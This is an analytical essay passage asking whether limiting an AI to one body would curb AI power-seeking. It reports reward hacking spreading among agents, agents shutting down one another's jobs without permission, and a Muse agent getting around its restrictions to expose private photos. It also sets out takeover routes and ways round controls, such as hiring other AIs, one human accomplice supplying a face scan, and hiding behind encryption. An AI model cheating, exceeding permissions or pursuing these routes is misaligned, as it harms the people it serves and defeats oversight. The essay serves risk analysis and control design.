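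Teams did worse than single agents on the sepsis task mostly because of diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the whole program, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they often treated this as somebody else's problem. Differences in testing the program, noticing the harm and fixing it accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write down the safety requirements worked best, bringing most teams close to the single agent's level.

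These teams lost part of their instructions even though every member had the same knowledge and training. Dai's argument doesn't cover this kind of control loss, which comes from dividing up the work and not from a conflict of values. But this loss may not reassure a ruler's opponents. The agents neglected a safety goal while doing their own tasks, and a ruler who wants soldiers to carry out an atrocity would be glad if each soldier regarded the whole operation as somebody else's responsibility.

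A ruler would have more to fear from cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents were told not to cheat on programming problems, but one of the tests for each problem was wrong, so only a cheat could pass them all. The first 14 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the agents in them were copies of one another. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

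An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed every agent the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents warned the rest, cheating reached 12% of agents after three rounds instead of 30%. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

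The result depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. An employer who filled every post with the same model would get the same honesty or the same weakness in all of them. Human officials also copy one another's corruption, but they differ enough that some usually stay honest.

Copies also coordinate badly in some settings. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents who served different people with a single agent who served everybody. It used five models and 77 scenarios in which the teams had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The paper reports results model by model, so each team apparently consisted of copies of one model. With Claude Opus 5, teams that shared a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result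 and the single agent achieved 64%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running on some other models shut down or shrank one another's jobs without permission several times per trial. These agents had different employers, so they had different aims though they ran on the same model. A power-seeker could avoid some of this conflict by giving all its workers the same aim.

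Better organization closed much of the gap. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader who was told to rank jobs by value and was the only one able to change them, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, clearer written instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. A mind that can't be copied can still supply a leader and a set of written rules.

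Being identical can make it harder for agents to coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could each complete up to eight jobs if their members spread their requests well. Groups running on the model Sol completed six on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. Presumably, identical agents with identical information tended to make the same choice, and the different numbers let them choose differently. Different numbers didn't help groups running on another model, Haiku, whose agents always made the same choice.

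These were small teams on short tasks, and later models may behave differently. But the results make it hard to assume that control loss disappears when every worker is a copy. Copies still need managers, rules and somebody responsible for the outcome, as human workers do. An organization of copies has a clear advantage in its size and in how quickly someone can assemble it, and a loss of 10% or 20% at each layer would not cancel that advantage.

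### Nine routes to power

The table sorts the main routes to power by whether a human has used them, what they need copied, and how much of each would be open to an AI confined to one body.

| Route | Human precedent | What needs copying | What a one-body AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and appointment | Stalin | Orders and rules | Fill posts with loyal people, if it has a say in appointments |
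| Wealth | De Soto, who bought an army | Goods or messages, at most | Earn money and pay people through a human or a company |
| Persuasion | Hitler's speeches and Rwandan radio, with limited effects | Messages | Publish widely and hold a few million conversations a year |
| Recruitment | Asahara | Nothing at first, then teachings | Give each early recruit far more attention than a human leader could |
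| Coup | Rawlings | News that the plotters have won | Help human officers to plan and to look certain of victory |
| Conquest with allies | Cortés | A tested procedure | Advise or back one side in an existing conflict |
| Instant workforce | None | Workers | Hire or subvert ordinary digital models, if they are available |
| Survival after destruction | None, though organizations survive | The power-seeker | Leave behind an organization and a successor |
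| Pooled learning | None | The power-seeker | Learn from reports and from other models' answers |

Stalin gained power by appointing people to posts, and an AI could do the same if somebody gave it that influence. Getting rich requires less permission, and it doesn't require a second copy of the AI, because one mind can write a program and sell it a million times. The AI would probably need a person or a company to hold the money, though, and they might keep it. Money also doesn't guarantee power, since De Soto paid for an army and still failed in Florida.

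Persuasion depends on copying words, which a one-body limit doesn't prevent, though the limit does reduce how many people an AI could answer individually. The limit affects recruitment less, because the AI would have to win over only the first few dozen followers, who could bring in the rest.

The plotters of a coup need to copy only the news that they have won. An AI could write that news, but it would still need people to hold the buildings unless it controlled machines that could do so. Conquest with allies requires copying a procedure that works, and an AI could advise one side in a war without copying any minds.

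The last three routes lack a human precedent because nobody has been able to duplicate a trained mind. An instant workforce requires copying only the workers, so an AI confined to one body could still get one by renting instances of ordinary models or, in Forethought's scenario, by secretly altering them to serve it. To survive its own destruction, an AI would need a backup of itself, since neither an organization nor a successor would bring it back. Pooled learning would also be more limited for a one-body AI, which could only read other models' written summaries or learn to imitate their answers, while Patel's mega-Sundar could take in its copies' experience directly.

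Six of the nine routes need no copied minds, but the limit could still remove more than a third of the risk, because the routes are not equally dangerous. People have tried the six for thousands of years, which is partly why they have precedents, and most attempts failed. The other three might work far better. Ngo points out in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that the danger to chimpanzees came from millions of humans who learned from one another, not from one clever human. He expects developers to copy an advanced AI many times because the copies could do more useful work, and to connect them so that they can share what they find. Such copying could give an AI the advantage that humans have had over chimpanzees, and limiting every AI to one body would prevent most of this copying.

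Ngo also doubts that such a group would always be more dangerous than a single, equally capable AI, since its members might develop different goals. The experiments with teams give this some support. But his comparison holds ability fixed, and the usual worry is that copying would make the group far more capable than any member.

Only a copying limit on every AI would prevent an instant workforce, and it would mean giving up the companies that Dai and Patel describe. By Dai's reasoning, a country that kept its copies would out-produce the countries that gave them up, so each government would have a reason to reject the limit or break it.

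## Adjusting for the ways an AI differs from a human ruler

Human rulers sleep for about a third of their lives, think about as fast as their enemies, and age. These limits don't result from being impossible to copy, so an AI confined to one body might have none of them. The human record could therefore understate how powerful such an AI would be. It could also overstate the AI's power, because human rulers can own property, hold office and rely on relatives, and an AI cannot.

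### What else has held human rulers back

A human ruler can oversee only as much as his speed allows, as the crowded days of the executives in Porter and Nohria's study show. He sleeps and falls ill, so he depends on guards and deputies, some of whom want his job. He also ages, so he cannot wait 50 years for the right war and has to settle for the crisis in front of him.

The limits of human skill may matter more than any of these. Nobody masters more than a few fields, so Asahara needed chemists and Stalin needed physicists. Each specialist is one more person who might refuse or go to the police. An AI that knew chemistry, law and accounting could manage with fewer people to pay, watch and fear.

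It is uncertain how many of these limits a one-body AI would escape. Nobody has built a mortal device with anything like human abilities, and one might turn out to be slow. In the persuasion trials of Hackenburg and colleagues, digital models wrote more than 500 times as fast as the human debaters. Writing isn't the same as thinking, though, and the calculations below assume a machine that thinks 50 times as fast as a person.

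### Speed as a substitute for copies

A machine that thinks $v$ times as fast as a person and runs for 24 hours a day does as much thinking as

$$\frac{24\,v}{8} = 3v$$

people on eight-hour days. With $v = 50$, that is 150 people. Even at human speed the machine does the work of three, simply because it never goes home.

For some work, one fast mind is better than 150 ordinary ones. A leader who can supervise eight people directly would need three layers of subordinates to employ 150, and if each layer lost 10% of his intention, the lowest would carry out about 73% of it. A single mind avoids this loss. It can also do work that people cannot divide among themselves, such as a long plan in which every step depends on the one before. A 30-year career contains about 54,000 working hours, and the fast machine would get through that much thinking in 45 days. Limiting a fast machine to one body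 would restrict this kind of thinking very little.

Speed helps much less when the machine has to wait for somebody. If waiting and physical work take up a share $w$ of the time a person would need for a task, the machine finishes it faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/v}.$$

With $v = 50$ and $w$ at 5%, the machine is about 14 times as fast as a person. If $w$ is 50%, it is only about twice as fast. Seizing power involves a lot of waiting. Stalin spent much of his seven years waiting for party congresses and for his rivals to quarrel, and thinking faster would have done little to make the next congress happen sooner.

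But a thousand copies would also have had to wait for the congress, so having to wait is no reason to think that the one-body limit makes an AI safer. A fast mind can also run many schemes at once and attend to each when something happens, much as it can interleave conversations. Waiting slows each scheme without reducing the number it can run.

Speed does not let a mind be in two places at once. A fast machine with an internet connection can send instructions to Lagos and Lima within a second, but it can't get inside a military network that has no outside connection, whereas somebody could smuggle a digital model into that network on a drive. Communication delays also matter more to a faster mind. A signal takes about a fifth of a second to travel halfway round the world and back through optical fiber, which is as long to this machine as ten seconds is to a person, so it would steer a distant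 robot clumsily. A fire that destroys the machine also destroys the equivalent of all 150 people.

### What an AI lacks

An AI has no legal standing. It can't own a bank account, sign a contract or hold public office, so a person or a company has to do these things for it. If the person who holds the account empties it, the AI can't sue. The best substitute for legal standing would probably be a company with compliant directors, but shareholders can replace directors, and new ones might switch the AI off.

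An AI also has no family or long-standing faction to rely on. Napoleon made three of his brothers kings because their fortunes depended on his, and Zinoviev and Kamenev could each count on a city's party organization. An AI would have to create such ties. Some people have grown devoted to chatbots, which suggests that it could create some, but attachment to a companion is very different from having a stake in a regime.

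Distrust is another obstacle. Some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). The restaurant-booking service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her computer.

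This handicap may not last. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), a journalist who calls herself one of the biggest skeptics about agents describes how one of OpenAI's agents won her over by noticing useful things without being asked. People tend to forgive a helpful assistant a lot, as Stalin's colleagues forgave him.

An AI's most serious handicap is that it depends on people for power, parts and repair. Steven Byrnes and his opponent spent most of their 2025 argument on this. The opponent thought that an AI could not survive the collapse of the economy it had attacked, because the electricity grid would fail within days, robots and chips would wear out within weeks or months with nobody making spares, and an AI with so little computing power would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to replace the lost industry.

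Byrnes defended his example of an AI with one chip, a solar panel and two robots. He argued that solar panels last for 30 years, well-kept chips last for decades, and one robot can repair the other. The AI could find usable chips in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions more in data centers. It could eventually make its own chips with simple machines that are too slow for any company to use today. His opponent had overlooked that the solar panel didn't rely on the grid. Once Byrnes pointed this out, the opponent agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

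That concession does not apply to a one-body AI, which could use the chips it found only as spare parts, if at all. A fast mind could control a few dozen robots in turn, since their arms move slowly compared with its thoughts, but that many robots could run a workshop, not a chip industry. The project would end when the device failed.

Depending on a working human society gives such an AI a good reason not to kill everybody, but no reason to avoid ruling people. That dependence also wouldn't protect a group whose work the AI didn't need.

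### Why an AI that might lose may not try

An AI that could take power might still decide that the attempt isn't worth the risk. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this choice, starting with the traits an AI would need before it could rationally try to take over the world. It must make plans, act on them consistently and include takeover among the options it considers. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period, since an AI that only has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take years. Carlsmith expects developers to build most of these traits on purpose, because a good assistant needs them too, though he finds the argument about long time horizons weaker.

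Such an AI would then weigh five things, which fit a simple inequality. Let $p$ be its chance of success, $S$ the value it places on a successful takeover, $F$ the value it places on a failed one, and $B$ the value of the best it can do without trying. Let $I$ be its inhibition, meaning how much it minds the lying or violence along the way. It tries if

$$pS + (1-p)F - I > B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B + I - F}{S - F}.$$

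Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and its ordinary job at 60, and its inhibitions lower the value of trying by 10. It will try only if its chance of success is above 70%. An AI with a modest goal would be more cautious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has done so. If that AI values doing the job quietly at 99 and has no inhibitions, it will try only if its chance of success is above 99%.

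Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily, by many different methods. If $p$ is almost 1, even a slight preference for ruling is enough to motivate an attempt. With many methods available, an AI that objects to one can choose another. When success is doubtful and the methods are few, its other motives start to matter. The one-body limit probably lowers $p$ and rules out methods that need copies, so a given amount of inhibition should be more likely to prevent an attempt.

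The limit also makes failure worse for the AI. A digital model that expected its operators to restore it from a backup might value failure at 30 instead of 0, and would then need only a 57% chance of success to try, instead of 70%. A mortal device can't expect to come back. But if its owners plan to scrap it anyway, it has less to lose. If its ordinary future is worth only 20 to it, it will try even at a 30% chance.

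All this assumes, as Carlsmith says he does, that the AI estimates its chances fairly well. About half of the military coups since 1950 failed, so human plotters either misjudge their chances or accept poor ones. Carlsmith also notes that an AI could take over without setting out to. It might only want a little more freedom or money, or better odds of survival, and each small step could be worth taking even if the whole plan would not be. The dictators Svolik studied became secure in much the same way, through small steps.

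### What agents may do in late 2026

Companies have begun to give AI agents some of the standing that an AI lacks. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, in September 2026 for people who paid $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to people who pay $20 (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a Dot has its own computer, keeps working between conversations, and can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. Ortiz adds that it can sign in to websites through a password manager, that it will get its own email address, and that OpenAI is working on sending Dots to meetings. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can negotiate for its user, for example for a better price on a car, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

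A person still approves the most important actions. When a Dot shops, the user checks the items and the total and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, and the Dot never sees the card number. Muse asks before it buys anything or sends an email, pays with a single-use card number, and gives its user a complete record of its actions. A separate agent called the Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. At work, actions that change something need human approval by default, though OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* notes that an agent's author can alter this setting.

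These controls have failed. In *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps*, Paul (2026) writes that Meta employees testing Muse reported shortly before its launch that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission. One had asked it to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its own restrictions and exposed private photos. The controls will probably also loosen, since Steele reports that OpenAI wants its agents to eventually have more say over purchases.

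More importantly, the controls protect a user from the agent. If the user is another AI, or a person who works for one, every request for approval goes to the power-seeker. The face scan is a real obstacle to a machine, but one human accomplice could supply a face. Later this year Meta plans to offer a version of Muse that it can't look into, because only the user will hold the encryption key. That would protect privacy, but it would also hide a power-seeker's staff from the company best placed to notice them.

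Dots and Muse run on ordinary digital models, so a company can start as many as its chips allow. An AI confined to one body that could hire them would have workers in a thousand places, and they could keep working after it was destroyed. They could do most of what a copy of the AI could do for it. The workers are also getting cheaper. Forlini reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the company's November model GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one seventh as much as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Limiting a single AI to one body therefore achieves little unless the limit also keeps that AI from using other people's AIs.

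### Two devices and nine routes

Two invented cases illustrate the difference. In the first, a hospital's scheduling office has an AI device that thinks at human speed, has no money and can't reach any other AI. In the second, a trading firm owns an AI device that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, runs the firm's mail and bank accounts and directs 1,000 hired agents. Nobody can copy either device, and both aim to gain dangerous power. The table compares them on each of the nine routes from the previous section.

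| Route | Slow device in the hospital | Fast device in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Office and appointment | Can do favors for staff who want better shifts | Drafts the firm's hiring and promotion decisions |
| Wealth | None, unless a person gives it some | $3.65 million a year if each agent clears $10 a day, in the firm's name |
| Persuasion | 144 ten-minute conversations a day | 144,000 a day through its agents |
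| Recruitment | An hour a day each for 24 people | An hour a day each for 24,000 people |
| Coup | Can advise an officer who comes to it | Can write to many officers at once, but needs their soldiers |
| Conquest with allies | Advice | Advice, money and supplies for one side |
| Instant workforce | None | 1,000 agents, and more as its income grows |
| Survival after destruction | Whatever its followers remember | Agents that follow its instructions until somebody stops them |
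| Pooled learning | Reads 360,000 words a day | Reads 18 million words a day |

The reading figures are based on a person reading 250 words a minute. The fast device could read 18,000 words a day from each of its 1,000 agents, so it could supervise all of them more closely than a chief executive supervises ten managers. Its agents could also talk to about 4.3 million people a month. Hiring agents would restore much of the reach lost to the one-body limit, if enough people were willing to talk.

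The firm's device still has weak points. The directors own the money and can dismiss it. The company that supplies the agents can close all 1,000 accounts in an afternoon, and agents that notice strange orders might refuse or report them. The device could spread its accounts over several suppliers and several people's names, but each of those people could betray it. Its chance of ruling a country is probably far below the 70% in the earlier example, so an open attempt would make no sense. It would make sense for the device to become indispensable to the firm, which would look like good work to the directors.

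Recruiting people is the slow device's only workable route to power. It could speak to 4,320 people once a month, often enough to keep its influence from fading, but most would be hospital staff who wanted to discuss their shifts. Even so, one devoted follower with a phone and $20 a month could hire an agent for the device, and one with savings could hire several. The hospital would have to enforce its ban on money and other AIs with everyone who talked to the device, which is harder than preventing copies because mortal hardware prevents those without any enforcement.

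### The limits societies put on office-holders

Societies have long treated one person in a powerful post as a danger, even though nobody could copy that person. They set terms of office and spending limits, send auditors, and separate duties so that the official who approves a payment isn't the one who makes it.

The evidence for audits is unusually good. In an experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but officials in some randomly chosen villages were told beforehand that an audit was certain. Engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had really cost, and Olken compared these estimates with what the officials claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit cut the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points,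 from a little under 30%.

Audits reduced the amount of missing money, but most of it still went missing. Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the paid jobs to their relatives. An AI whose accounts were closely watched might likewise turn to influence that audits don't measure, such as a say in appointments.

Audits would work better on an AI than on people in one respect, because software can log every action. But an AI that does the work of 150 people would also produce 150 people's worth of logs, and human auditors could read only a sample. They would need help from other AIs, which is safe only if those AIs don't share the faults of the one they are checking. Spending limits would carry over easily, since a bank can refuse a payment no matter who requests it, but they would do little against persuasion, which costs almost nothing.

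Limiting each AI to one body might strengthen the separation of duties. Two instances of the same digital model, one making a company's payments and the other checking them, are likely to have the same blind spots. If nobody could copy an AI, the payer and the checker would be different minds with different histories, as two human officials are.

Terms of office need the most adjustment. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person would do 200 years' worth of thinking in a four-year term, so its term would have to be far shorter to limit its scheming in the same way. A fixed end also gives the AI less reason to behave well, because an AI that expects its owners to scrap it next month has little to lose. Human presidents usually leave office for a pension and a quiet life, and some who expected prison instead have refused to leave. The owners of an AI that cannot be copied could offer it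 a similar retirement by moving it, at the end of its term, to work that gives it no accounts, no staff and no say over anybody's job.
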